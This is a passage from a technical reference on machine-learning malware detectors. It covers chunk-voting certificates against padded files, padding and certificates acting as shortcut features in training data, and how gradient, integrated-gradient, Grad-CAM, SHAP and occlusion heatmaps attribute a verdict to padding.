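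The protection also depends on how the classifier computes its output. Many classifiers compute one total for "malicious" and another for "harmless", then convert them into probabilities with softmax, a function that depends only on the difference between the totals. Appended bytes can then lower the probability of malware by raising the harmless total more than the malicious one, even when no weight is negative. Gibert and colleagues found this fault in the non-negative MalConv supplied for a public evasion contest. They couldn't find the original weights or code and failed to reproduce the published results, so they left the method out of their comparison. The argument for the method is sound if the network has a single malware score, but how much it reduces the classifier's performance still needs to be measured independently.

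### Letting chunks of the file vote

Chunk voting, an idea that came from work on images, limits how much any one part of the file can affect the result. Gibert, Zizzo and Le published a version for altered and appended bytes in 2023, and Gibert and colleagues extended it in 2024. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) cites the 2023 paper and DRSM, another malware classifier based on chunk voting.

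The classifier is trained on one randomly placed chunk of each file, for example 512 bytes. To classify a new file, the software divides the whole file into chunks of that size and classifies each one separately. Each chunk's label counts as one vote, and the file gets the majority label, with a tie counted as malware. An appended chunk can add a vote, but it can't displace another chunk the way a window can in MalConv.

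When a classifier labels each chunk of a file separately and takes a majority vote, it is possible to prove that a given amount of padding can't change the result. Researchers call such a proof a certificate. Suppose 14 of a file's 19 chunks are classified as malware and 5 as harmless, and an attacker appends eight more. Each added chunk counts as only one vote, whatever bytes the attacker chooses. Even if all eight are classified as harmless, the vote is 14 to 13 and the file is still classified as malware. A tie also counts as malware, so the attacker would need at least ten added chunks to reverse the verdict.

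Altering existing chunks does more damage than adding new ones. When a chunk switches from malware to harmless, one side loses a vote and the other gains it, so the lead shrinks by two. With the same 14 to 5 count, four switched votes give 10 to 9, and a fifth reverses the result. To withstand changes to d chunks, the malware side needs a lead of 2d votes, compared with d votes for d added chunks. The number of chunks affected also depends on where the altered stretch starts. A stretch of 1,024 bytes covers two 512-byte chunks if it starts on a chunk boundary, but otherwise it overlaps three.

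The eight-vote example assumes that the appended bytes begin a new chunk. If the file ends partway through a chunk, they also change that last chunk. If its vote switches from malware to harmless, the count becomes 13 to 14 and the file passes. Gibert and colleagues' published condition for appended bytes subtracts only one vote for the altered chunk, but the switch changes the margin by two, so in this borderline case the condition certifies a file that can evade detection. Their software mostly avoids the problem by first extending the headers and every section to a whole number of chunks, so that added content starts a new chunk. A file that already has an overlay could still end partway through a chunk.

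Certificates hold for fewer files as the amount of added or altered content grows. With MalConv as the chunk classifier and 512-byte chunks, the shares of files that Gibert and colleagues could certify were:

| Content, relative to the file's original size | Added | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94.94% | 93.49% |
| 20% | 93.68% | 88.21% |
| 30% | 91.57% | 80.46% |
| 40% | 88.49% | 62.49% |
| 50% | 85.57% | 0% |
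| 90% | 43.06% | not given |
| 100% | 0% | not given |

In the attack with 10,000 bytes in the overlay and slack, the voting classifier's detection rate fell only from 96.8 to 95.8 per cent, while ordinary MalConv's fell from 94.2 to 85.0 per cent. A defence that deletes random bytes from several copies of the file and combines the results did worse than no defence: its detection rate fell from 97.8 to 73.8 per cent.

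A large amount of filler can still outvote the program if the chunk classifier takes filler for harmless content. In the 130 MB file that Kopriva found, the malware took up only 24 kB, or about one part in 5,400. Every chunk has to vote as harmless or malicious, because the researchers didn't implement an option to abstain. Removing the overlay first would solve this for appended filler. Voting would then limit the effect of slack bytes and small extra sections, which removal leaves in place.

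Voting also lowers accuracy on ordinary files. MalConv's accuracy on the test set fell from 96.96 per cent to between 92.90 and 96.23, depending on the chunk size. Gibert and colleagues put the overall loss at about 2 percentage points, but AvastConv lost more than 11 on the validation set, the files used to check the model during development. Smaller chunks generally give stronger guarantees because they produce more votes. A 10,000-byte file has only three chunks of 4,096 bytes, so an attacker who changes two of them controls the majority of the votes.

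A majority vote has particular trouble with malware hidden inside a legitimate program. Raff and colleagues described this as a common situation in which most of the file correctly looks harmless and only a small part is malicious. MalConv's maximum can pick out that small part, but in a majority vote the harmless parts outvote it, even without padding.

Raff and colleagues had also tried training on separate chunks in 2017 but abandoned the approach. Their chunk classifiers reached up to 95 per cent accuracy at first but often only 65 to 80 per cent on new files, and averaging the results for several random chunks didn't help. Much of a malicious program is standard code that harmless programs share, so a network trained to label every chunk malicious tends to memorise the training files. The later results look much better, perhaps partly because every chunk of the file contributes to the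 result. But they come from BODMAS, a collection with many near-copies. When Basciano and colleagues kept only one malicious BODMAS file for each distinct set of code sections, they removed 79.8 per cent of the malware. Memorised chunks would help on a test set full of such copies, so accuracy on malware with new code could be considerably lower.

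## How a classifier learns to treat padding as malicious

In the toy network with two filters, appended bytes lowered the score because they triggered a filter that counted towards a harmless verdict. Training can also give such a filter the opposite weight, so that padding raises the score. If padding is more common in the training set's malware than in its harmless software, a classifier that uses it makes fewer mistakes during training. Padding is then a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in that collection but has no bearing on what a program does.

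*Bias in the Shadows* (2026), a paper on encrypted network traffic, describes a method of finding shortcuts based on the assumption that they are easier to learn than relevant features. That seems likely for padding, because a window full of one repeated value looks the same in every file. MalConv would need only one filter to recognise it, whereas malicious code varies from family to family.

### A worked example

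Suppose a training set has 10,000 malicious files, 30 per cent of which contain padding, and 10,000 harmless files, 3 per cent of which do.

| | Padded | Not padded |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 3,000 | 7,000 |
| Harmless | 300 | 9,700 |

A rule that labels every padded file malicious and every other file benign would classify 12,700 of the 20,000 files correctly, or 63.5 per cent. Guessing would get 50 per cent, so a classifier can improve its accuracy in training by using padding, even if it has learned nothing about code.

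Padding is ten times as common in the malicious files as in the benign ones (0.30 / 0.03), so its likelihood ratio is 10. This ratio is easier to combine with other evidence if scores are converted to log-odds. The log-odds of a score p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at a score of 0.5, negative below that and positive above it. If the two classes are the same size, a file starts at log-odds of 0. If the features are also independent within each class, each one adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, so padding adds ln 10, or about 2.30.

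Now take a harmless file whose other features give log-odds of −1.5. On those features alone it scores 1/(1 + e^1.5) = 0.18, well below the threshold of 0.5. It also contains padding, which raises the log-odds to −1.5 + 2.30 = 0.80 and the score to 0.69, and the classifier flags it. The same happens to any padded harmless file that would score between 0.09 and 0.5 on its other features. (The absence of padding is weak evidence too. Its likelihood ratio is 0.70 / 0.97, which subtracts 0.33, so an otherwise identical file without padding would score 0.14.)

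Malicious and benign files are rarely equally common outside a training set. In the example, which assumes they are, 91 per cent of padded files are malicious. On a computer where one file in 1,000 is malicious, only about 1 per cent of padded files would be malicious at the same padding rates. The likelihood ratio would still be 10, but a threshold of 0.5 on these scores makes sense only if half of all files are malware.

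The assumption that the features are independent is also doubtful. Many of the padded malicious files might belong to one family and share code. Padding and code would then be partly the same evidence, and adding their separate contributions would count it twice. A network trained on all the features together can divide the weight between padding and code. It can also learn exceptions, such as giving padding less weight in files that look like installers, but it has only 300 padded harmless files to learn them from.

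The counts also determine which way a feature pushes the score, whatever its intended meaning. Whenever a screen flagged a suspected attack on the model, Basciano and colleagues added a warning line to the text description given to their detectors. On their development data, the screen raised the warning for 16.67 per cent of harmless files and 2.00 per cent of malicious ones, so the detectors learned to associate the warning with harmless files. Adding it pushed A2 and S1Mal further towards harmless verdicts, and their detection rates fell to 33 and 28 per cent.

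### Harmless files with padding or large overlays

Several common kinds of harmless file resemble padded malware. Installers and self-extracting archives (programs that unpack files stored inside them) need the data in their overlays, but the training labels don't distinguish that data from filler. A signed program's overlay contains a certificate that identifies the publisher. Programs with 4,096-byte alignment can contain a lot of slack.

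The certificate shows that a classifier can also learn to associate part of the overlay with harmless software. *Beyond the Wrapper* (Mohammed and Zhang, 2026) studied classifiers that work from tables of measurements, including whether a file contains certain short byte patterns. It focused mainly on packing, which compresses or encrypts a program so that it unpacks itself when it runs. In the main experiments, all the malware was packed, and the researchers varied the share of harmless files that were packed from none to all. For each mix, a tool called TRUSTEE built a small decision tree that imitated the classifier, and the researchers looked up the tree's most important features in the files.

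When no harmless files were packed, the top feature in four of five runs was an instruction pattern that Microsoft's compiler produces and packing hides. Once a fifth of the harmless files were packed, byte patterns from certificates became prominent, and they usually remained the top feature in the other mixes. In one run, such a pattern appeared in 2,789 of 4,395 harmless files but only 180 of 4,396 malicious ones. This gives a likelihood ratio of about 15 in favour of harmlessness, so by the method of the worked example, the pattern's presence subtracts 2.7 from the log-odds that a file is malicious, slightly more than padding added.

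A valid signature is some evidence that a program is legitimate, but a classifier that matches byte patterns doesn't check whether the signature is valid. Such a classifier also puts small developers who don't sign their programs at a disadvantage. Their installers lack a signature that would lower the malware score, but may still have overlay content that raises it.

### Harmless files from a single source

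The 3 per cent in the worked example describes the harmless files in the training set, which may differ greatly from harmless files in general. Malware is easy to collect because volunteers share it online. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (Raff and Nicholas, 2020) reports that most researchers get their harmless files by copying the programs from an installation of Windows. Models trained this way can learn to look for the words "Microsoft Windows" and classify everything else as malware. Raff and Nicholas found the problem in almost all the papers they cite, except those from companies with private collections. They knew of no work that had measured how diverse collections of harmless files are.

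*EMBER* (2018), which introduced the collection of the same name, describes an early example. The developers of a free detection tool trained it on 1,447 harmless files from Windows and nearly 16,000 malicious files from elsewhere. Critics suggested that the tool mostly separated Windows files from other files.

A Windows system folder also supplies few padded harmless files, because it mostly contains installed components, many of them built by one company with similar tools, and few installers or self-extracting archives. Perasso and colleagues took the 210 harmless files for their heatmap measurements from such a folder. Suppose that 15 per cent of harmless programs in general contain padding or a similar overlay, but only 3 per cent of those in the system folder do. The true likelihood ratio is then 2 instead of 10, and padding should add 0.69 to the log-odds, not 2.30. The harmless file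 from the example would score 0.31 and pass, so in this case the choice of folder alone causes the false positive.

A wider search helps but can still miss installers. For *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Malware Classification* (2023), researchers installed all the community-maintained packages of Chocolatey, a software catalogue for Windows, on a clean machine and collected the executables from its disk. They obtained 16,611 harmless files from more than 1,400 signers. But this method collects an installer only if a copy of it stays on the disk.

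The labels can introduce a further bias. Researchers often upload files to VirusTotal, label a file malicious if more than 30 per cent of the antivirus engines flag it and harmless if none do, and discard the rest. Raff and Nicholas point out that this removes harmless programs that look suspicious, and that engines can raise considerably more false alarms on packed harmless files. If padding also causes false alarms, the rule discards some of the examples from which a classifier could learn that padding can be harmless.

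The rule can also discard padded malware. It would have discarded Mertens's archive with the billion-byte file, because only 3 of 54 engines flagged it, which puts it in the excluded middle range. Filtering by antivirus verdicts could therefore make the link between padding and malware look stronger or weaker than it is. The only way to find out which is to count the padded files in both classes.

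### The missing false-positive rate

No published study appears to have measured how often a classifier flags padded harmless files. The closest measurement concerns packing. In *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* (2018), Fleshman, Raff and colleagues tested whether classifiers had learned to treat packed files as malicious, because most of the packed files in the training data were. They ran UPX, a common packer, on a test set of about 80,000 files, split almost evenly between harmless and malicious, and compared the classifiers' results before and after.

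MalConv flagged 9.3 per cent of the harmless files in their original form and 31.9 per cent after packing. A simpler classifier based on short byte sequences went from 7.9 to 25.2 per cent. Fleshman and colleagues attributed the increase mainly to the imbalance in the training data. For three of the four commercial antivirus products they tested, false positives fell or barely changed after packing, but the products missed much more malware, and one product's detection rate dropped from 99.5 to 60.8 per cent.

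These figures don't measure the effect of padding, which leaves a program's original content in place. Packing hides most of that content, including anything the classifier counted as evidence of harmlessness, and also adds a suspicious feature. Even so, MalConv classified 68.1 per cent of the packed harmless files as harmless, so it hadn't simply learned to treat every packed file as malicious.

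The gap exists partly because researchers who study padding mostly study evasion. Fleshman and colleagues also tested small changes that don't affect how a program runs, including appended bytes, but only on malicious files. They reasoned that developers of harmless software are unlikely to want a malicious verdict. This makes sense for a study of attacks, but installer developers add large overlays without trying to influence the verdict. The score of 0.69 in the worked example shows how the error can arise, but doesn't measure how common it is. Researchers could measure that by scoring a varied set of harmless files before and after adding filler, and by scoring real installers separately.

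### File length as a shortcut

A classifier can also learn to judge files by their length without being given the length as a number, for example through the fill token. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues found this in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) when they tested the version of MalConv without negative weights. Appended bytes shouldn't have been able to lower its score, yet 0.6 per cent of the altered malicious files evaded it, and random bytes worked as well as chosen ones. The files that evaded it were all small, and the appended section made up half of each finished file.

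The researchers found that both this network and ordinary MalConv treated the fill token as slightly malicious. This was probably because the malware in their training set was shorter on average than the harmless software, so it received more fill. They concluded that the appended bytes had replaced some of the fill and removed the small contribution that had kept these files above the threshold.

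MalConv's use of maxima complicates that explanation, because thousands of windows of pure fill remain even after a small file doubles in length, so the maxima shouldn't change. The window where the file ends seems a more likely cause, because appended bytes replace the fill there. Either way, the fill token introduces a bias against short files, which would affect small harmless utilities more than large installers. Fleshman and colleagues suggest representing the token by a list of zeros throughout training so that it can't acquire any weight.

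Resizing byte images to a fixed height also lets a classifier estimate a file's length from the height of its header band. A 1,024-byte header takes up about a tenth of a 10,000-byte program, or 23 of the 224 rows in the resized image. In a 2 MB program, the same header takes up about a ninth of one row. Appended padding lengthens the file and so makes the band thinner.

Two bachelor theses from Delft University of Technology, both from June 2026, offer evidence on whether networks use such clues. Both students trained a standard image network on 10,010 unpacked Windows and Linux files in 14 classes, 12 of them malware and two harmless. *Why Does Aggressive Resizing Preserve Malware Image Classification Performance?* (Mitu, 2026) reports that accuracy stayed above 99 per cent when the pictures shrank to 8 by 8 pixels. At a single pixel it was up to 43 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for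 guessing.

Sixty-four pixels can't show much of a program's code. Mitu lists file size and padding among the possible explanations but didn't test either. But the networks trained on large pictures evidently used finer detail, because their accuracy fell sharply when Mitu shrank the test pictures and enlarged them again. A network trained on small pictures learns to rely on whatever information remains in them.

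Cardeira (2026), in *Malware Through the Lens of Computer Vision*, did test file size. A simple classifier that received only the size of each file identified the class of every unpacked sample. It also reached at least 94 per cent in five of the six conditions in which software had packed or otherwise altered the files. The exception was a packer called MPRESS, which left nearly all classes with files between 25 and 29 KB. Three conditions show how the size-only classifier compares with the image network:

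| Files | File size alone | Greyscale byte images |
|---|---|---|
| Unpacked | 100% | 100% |
| Compressed with zlib | 95.0% | 49.6% |
| Packed with MPRESS | 52.5% | 96.5% |

The network scored 49.6 per cent on the zlib files, far lower than if it had learned to use file size. Compressed data looks like noise at any length, so resizing may have removed any sign of the original file size. On the MPRESS files, size wasn't enough, so the network must have used something else. The results on the unpacked files don't show whether the network used size, because both methods scored 100 per cent and every sample had a near-copy in another part of the data. Cardeira concludes that the networks probably combine shortcuts with real features of each class, but can't say how much they depend on size.

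Cardeira also tested whether the top or bottom rows mattered in pictures that show how random each part of a file is. Blacking out rows at either edge reduced accuracy on two kinds of compressed file to little better than guessing. But when Cardeira cropped the bottom ten rows, where any filler at the end of the picture would lie, and retrained the network, accuracy stayed at 99 per cent or above. The network didn't need those rows, and the black bands had probably lowered accuracy because they were unlike anything in its training data.

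The samples in both theses were synthetic, and Cardeira couldn't find out how the variants were made, so file size may separate the classes much more neatly than it does in real malware. The students measured how well a network sorts files into classes, mostly malware families, so their results don't give a false-positive rate for harmless files.

### When padding is real evidence

A classifier should still take padding into account, because without that feature it would miss some malware that it could have caught. Attackers do pad malware, and a harmless program rarely has hundreds of megabytes of one repeated value after its last section. If the rates and the two assumptions in the worked example held wherever the classifier was used, 69 per cent of files with that score would be malicious, so flagging the file would be reasonable.

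The weight of 2.30 is only as reliable as the sample it was estimated from, and it can outweigh all the other evidence in a file. If attackers stop padding their files, the weight no longer helps to catch them, but it still raises the scores of harmless padded programs. A single weight for "padded" also treats a few thousand slack bytes from a linker the same as a huge unexplained overlay, which is much stronger evidence of malware.

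Packing raises the same problem. Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues point out in *When Malware is Packin' Heat* that developers also pack harmless programs to protect their intellectual property and prevent licence abuse. Packing can therefore justify a closer look at a file, but it doesn't show that the file is malicious.

A detector can use padding in the same limited way, as a reason to unpack the overlay, score the file without it or run the program in a sandbox. Basciano and colleagues similarly recommend showing their warning line to the analyst separately instead of giving it to the model. An analyst who sees a score of 0.18 and a note about a large overlay knows what to check, but one who sees only a score of 0.69 can't tell that padding caused it.

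## How a heatmap of a file is computed

To learn that padding raised a file's score to 0.69, an analyst needs an attribution, a number for each part of the file that estimates how much that part contributed to the score. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines these contributions relative to a baseline, an input that represents the absence of anything to detect. Different methods of computing attributions can give very different numbers for the same padding.

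### The gradient at the embedding

The simplest attribution for an input number xᵢ is the gradient, the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ. It is the rate at which the score f(x) changes when only xᵢ changes slightly. For example, xᵢ could be the brightness of a pixel in a photograph. A byte-level classifier, however, treats byte values as categories, so a slight change to a byte has no meaning.

Coull and Gardner (2019), in *Activation Analysis of a Byte-Based Deep Neural Network for Malware Classification*, got round this by starting one layer later. Their network's embedding has ten numbers per byte, and those can change slightly. They computed an attribution for each of the ten and added them up to get one value per byte. MalConv has eight numbers per byte, so its gradient at byte i is a list of eight derivatives. One way to turn the list into a single attribution is

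aᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼ × ∂f/∂zᵢⱼ

where zᵢⱼ is the jth embedding number of byte i. The product follows the practice for linear models, in which a feature contributes its weight times its value.

A gradient describes how the score responds to very small changes in the file, so it can be zero for an input that matters. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the whole rise came from increasing x. In MalConv, any window that supplies no filter's maximum has a gradient of zero.

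The last step of a classifier also flattens the score. When a network converts a total z into a score p = 1/(1 + e^−z), the slope is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 but only 0.0099 at 0.99. The slope scales the gradient of every byte in a file by the same factor, so the pattern within the file stays the same, but an analyst can't compare the raw gradients of a borderline file with those of a confidently detected one.

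### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, measures the gradient at many points between the baseline and the file instead of only at the file. With x′ as the baseline and t running from 0 to 1, the attribution of input number i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the file, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the change in the input number. In the flat example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average is 0.5, so x gets an attribution of 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is the whole rise in the output.

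That result follows from a general rule called completeness. The attributions always add up to the difference between the two scores:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = f(x) − f(x′)

Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradients at m evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5 per cent of the score difference, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise checking the total and adding points if it is too far from the score difference. Perasso and colleagues used 50 points for their two malware networks.

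For a byte-level classifier, the path runs through the embedding. The point halfway between the fill token's numbers and a real byte's numbers usually matches no byte, so most of the gradients come from inputs that no file could produce. Completeness still holds, but it guarantees only that the total is right, not that the method has divided it sensibly among the bytes.

### The choice of baseline

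Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries*, applied integrated gradients to a version of MalConv that reads 1 MB. They wanted a baseline that was as uniform as possible and to which the network didn't respond. They chose an empty file, which the network receives as a million fill tokens, because it produced no malware response, while a file filled with zero-valued bytes got a malware score of 20 per cent.

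The choice of baseline changes the sum of the attributions because, by completeness, they add up to the file's score minus the baseline's score. If a malicious file scores 0.95, its attributions add up to 0.95 when the baseline is the empty file, which scores 0, and to 0.75 when the baseline is the file of zeros, which scores 0.20.

The effect on padding is larger. The formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so a byte that equals the baseline at its position gets an attribution of exactly zero, however much the network relies on it. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) illustrates this with a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If the baseline is a blood sugar of zero, a patient with that fatal level gets zero attribution for it. The same happens to padding:

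| Part of the input | Baseline: empty file | Baseline: zero bytes |
|---|---|---|
| padding made of zero bytes | can receive attribution | always 0 |
| padding made of other bytes | can receive attribution | can receive attribution |
| fill tokens after the end of the file | always 0 | can receive attribution |

Linkers often fill slack with zeros, so a heatmap with the zero baseline would leave much of the slack blank even if the classifier depended on it. With the empty file as the baseline, the heatmap can show the weight the network gives to slack and appended zeros, but not the weight it gives to the fill token. A developer who suspects that a classifier judges files by their length would therefore need a different baseline or method.

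Coull and Gardner used GradientSHAP, which averages over many randomly drawn comparison files instead of relying on a single baseline. They made 1,000 draws from a set of 4,000 files, half of them malicious. The attributions account for the difference between a file's score and the average score of the comparison files. No byte value is designated as blank, because the comparison files contain different bytes at any given position. But the result for padding depends on what the comparison files contain at the same distance from the start. At the position of an overlay, one comparison file might contain code and another might contain fill.

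### Grad-CAM

Networks that read byte images usually have many layers, and researchers often explain them with Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, developed for photographs. It assigns attributions to positions in the last convolutional layer instead of to pixels. In that layer, each filter produces a small map of its responses, called a channel. Let Aₖ(i) be the response of channel k at position i, Z the number of positions, and y the network's total for the class in question before it becomes a probability. Grad-CAM first gives each channel a weight, the average gradient over its map:

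wₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i)

It then adds up the weighted channels at each position and sets negative results to zero:

heat(i) = max(0, Σₖ wₖ × Aₖ(i))

The toy network from the discussion of appended bytes is small enough to do this by hand. It had two filters, with weights of 3 and −2 on their maxima, and the appended window turned a malware verdict into a harmless one. The gradient for filter A is 3 at the code window, which supplies A's maximum, and 0 at the other two windows, so the channel's weight is 3/3 = 1. For filter B it is −2/3. The heat of the code window is 1 × 0.9 − 2/3 × 0.1 = 0.83, and the other windows come out as follows:

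| Window | Heat for "malware" | Heat for "harmless" | Gradient × response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: headers | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 2: code | 0.83 | 0 | 2.7 |
| 3: appended bytes | 0 | 1.03 | −4.0 |

The malware heatmap shows only the code. It omits the appended bytes, which determined the verdict, because they lowered the malware score and Grad-CAM removes negative values. The analyst has to compute a second heatmap for the harmless class to see those bytes. That heatmap also shows some heat in the headers, which no longer affect the score, because the averaging gives every position in a channel the same weight whether or not the network used the response there.

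The last column avoids both problems by multiplying each response by the gradient at its own position before adding up the channels, and by keeping the sign. Its values add up to −1.3, the network's total for the file. HiResCAM uses this method, and *Through the Static* (Brosolo, Vinod P. and Conti, 2025) applied it to malware images alongside Grad-CAM. Raff and colleagues had used a similar signed map, sparse-CAM, for MalConv. It marks only the windows that supply a filter's maximum.

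Grad-CAM's other weakness on byte images is its coarse grid. Selvaraju and colleagues used networks that gave a 14 by 14 grid, which they enlarged to the size of the photograph. ResNet-18, the network in de Jonge's thesis, ends in a 7 by 7 grid for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. When a 2 MB program fills that picture, each of the grid's seven rows covers about 300,000 bytes. The smooth detail in the enlarged heatmap comes from interpolation. *The Road Less Traveled* (2025) compared three methods on the same malware images, and for one family all three highlighted the header. The class activation map marked the header's leftmost part, while the other two concentrated on a specific point just after it.

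Many heatmaps are also scaled as a last step. *SeqNet* (2022) divides each displayed stretch by its largest value, and CrowdStrike's *Seeing Malware Through the Eyes of a Convolutional Neural Network*, which covers a network for malicious scripts, scales values to between 0 and 1. The brightest patch in every file then has the value 1, even if it contributed almost nothing, so equally bright padding in two files may have had very different effects.

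### Occlusion, LIME and SHAP

Occlusion needs no gradients. It replaces a region R of the input, runs the classifier again and records the change:

effect(R) = f(x) − f(x with R replaced)

A positive result means the region raised the score. The method works on any classifier that returns scores, but it takes one run per region, whereas Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and a partial backward pass.

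LIME and SHAP, two related methods, replace many regions at once. LIME replaces random combinations of regions and fits a simple linear model to the resulting scores. Each region's coefficient in that model is its attribution. SHAP estimates each region's Shapley value, which is the average change in the score when that region is added to different combinations of the others. In de Jonge's experiment on roughly 1,500 test images, Grad-CAM took 35 seconds, SHAP took 27 minutes and LIME took 31 minutes.

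All three methods depend on what fills the gap, much as integrated gradients depends on its baseline. De Jonge's occlusion test set the region to zero, which is black in a photograph but an ordinary byte value in a program. Code replaced with zeros looks like padding. If the classifier has learned that long runs of zeros suggest malware, the score may rise, and it will seem that the original code was lowering it. De Jonge repeated the test with random noise and got similar results, so this probably wasn't a serious problem. For SHAP, the thesis used software that fills each gap based on its surroundings. A small gap inside a uniform overlay would be filled with almost the same content as before, and SHAP would show that the padding there had no effect.

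Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, found no replacement that works well in general for photographs. The replacements that removed the most information also produced the most unnatural images, and a network's score on such an image may drop only because the network was not trained on anything similar.

The effect of appended padding is easier to test than that of slack. If the whole file fits into the network's input, replacing the overlay with fill tokens gives the network the same input as cutting the overlay off, and the training data included many shorter files. Slack has no such replacement, because fill tokens never occur in the middle of a file. Deleting the slack would also shift everything after it forward, which changes how those bytes are divided among MalConv's 500-byte windows.

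### From bytes to regions

A heatmap of a million separate bytes is hard to read, so researchers combine the attributions by region. For a classifier that reads the byte sequence, this takes four steps:

1. Combine the embedding numbers of each byte. Demetrio and colleagues took the mean of the eight values, and Coull and Gardner took the sum of their ten. Only the sum preserves completeness, since the means add up to an eighth of the score difference.
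2. Assign each byte to a region. Position 7,000 in the sequence is byte 7,000 of the file, so the section table gives exact boundaries for the headers, the sections, the slack and the overlay.
3. Add up the attributions in each region.
4. Normalise the totals so that files with different scores can be compared. Demetrio and colleagues divided each region's total by the sum of the absolute values of all the totals.

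Coull and Gardner merged neighbouring bytes whose attributions had the same sign into segments, rather than using predefined regions. They then looked up what each segment contained.

Summing the attributions of the bytes in each region favours large regions. If the bytes of a 5,000-byte code section and a 120-byte stretch of slack have the same average attribution, the code's total is about 42 times as large. Averaging per byte removes the effect of size, but then a tiny region containing one byte with a high attribution can rank above the code.

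The third step also determines whether the result keeps its direction. A signed total is positive if the region pushed the score towards malware and negative if it pushed towards harmless. Demetrio and colleagues show the two directions in red and blue. Perasso and colleagues instead measured magnitude. They squared all the attributions, added up the squares in each region and divided by the sum for the whole file:

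share(R) = Σ(i in R) Σⱼ aᵢⱼ² / Σ(all i) Σⱼ aᵢⱼ²

Because squares are never negative, this share measures how strongly the network's output responded to a region, but not in which direction. Squaring also gives more weight to concentrated attributions. One value of 0.10 counts as much as a hundred values of 0.01, whose sum is ten times larger.

The following invented file scores 0.60 against a baseline of 0, and the two kinds of total differ for the overlay. For simplicity, magnitude here is the sum of absolute values instead of squares.

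| Region | Towards malware | Towards harmless | Signed total | Signed share | Magnitude share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| headers | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0.15 | 21% | 15% |
| code | 0.60 | −0.10 | 0.50 | 71% | 43% |
| slack | 0.02 | −0.07 | −0.05 | −7% | 5% |
| overlay | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0 | 0% | 37% |

Some of the overlay's bytes raised the score and others lowered it by the same amount, so the signed share wrongly suggests that the classifier ignores the overlay. The overlay's magnitude share is nearly as large as the code's. Slack has a small share in both columns, but only the signed column shows that it made the file look less like malware. The direction matters to a defender because bytes that lower the score create a risk of evasion, while bytes that raise it create a risk of false positives. A large magnitude share could indicate either risk.

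### From picture rows to sections

With a byte image, the second step is no longer exact. *CAM-Guided Saliency Cutout and Image-Based Malware Classification* (2026) cautions that the highlighted parts of a malware image may reflect padding, section structure or artefacts of the conversion, and telling these apart requires mapping the image back to the file.

De Jonge enlarges the 224-by-224 heatmap to the size of the original picture and averages the values in each row. A section of n bytes starting at byte s covers rows ⌊s/W⌋ to ⌊(s + n)/W⌋, where W is the picture's width and the brackets mean rounding down. The section's attribution is the average of those rows' values.

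The 10,000-byte program from the first section of this reference had a picture 32 pixels wide and 236 slack bytes after its data, starting at byte 7,444. By the formula, the slack covers rows 232 to 240, counting from 0. Row 232 also holds the last 20 bytes of data. Row 240 holds only the first 32 bytes of the overlay, because the slack ends exactly where that row begins. So 52 of the 288 bytes in those nine rows aren't slack. Sections often end on a row boundary, since alignment sizes and picture widths are mostly powers of two. A developer can avoid the extra row by rounding down (s + n − 1)/W instead.

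Resizing loses more detail than rounding does. Each row of the resized picture of a 2 MB program represents about 9,400 bytes, and enlarging the heatmap afterwards can't restore the section boundaries within a row. Small sections that share a row all get the same value. De Jonge also scored only the header and the named sections, so slack counts as part of the section before it, and the overlay, which has no name in the section table, gets no score of its own.

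### A maximum of two windows

An attribution doesn't measure what would happen without the padding, even with exact boundaries and a sensible baseline. Suppose a classifier's score is the larger of two responses, 0.6 from a window of code and 0.8 from a window of padding, and both responses are 0 in the baseline.

On the straight path from the baseline to the file, the response at point t is 0.6t for the code and 0.8t for the padding. The score is the maximum of the two, and the padding's response is larger along the whole path, so the gradient is 1 for the padding and 0 for the code. Integrated gradients therefore attributes 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 to the padding and nothing to the code. These attributions sum to the score, as completeness requires, and the heatmap shows the padding as responsible for 100 per cent of it. But removing the padding only lowers the score to the code's 0.6, so with a threshold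 of 0.5 the classifier still labels the file malware.

| Method | Code | Padding |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0 | 0.8 |
| Shapley value | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Occlusion | 0 | 0.2 |

The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the windows can be added. If the code is added first, it adds 0.6 and the padding adds 0.2. If the padding is added first, it adds 0.8 and the code adds nothing. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar case, a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, where integrated gradients assigns all the credit to one input and the Shapley value splits it equally. They call a preference for one method over the other somewhat subjective.

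Occlusion better suits a defender who wants to know whether padding caused a verdict, because it measures how much the score drops when the padding is removed. If the code's response is 0.6, the score drops by 0.2. If the response is 0.3, the score drops by 0.5, to 0.3, and the verdict changes. Integrated gradients produces the same heatmap in both cases, with 0.8 for the padding and 0 for the code. The padding's Shapley value does differ, at 0.5 and 0.65, but it overstates the drop in both cases. MalConv takes a maximum like this for each of its 128 filters, so padding can have a large share of its heatmap without necessarily having a large effect on the score.

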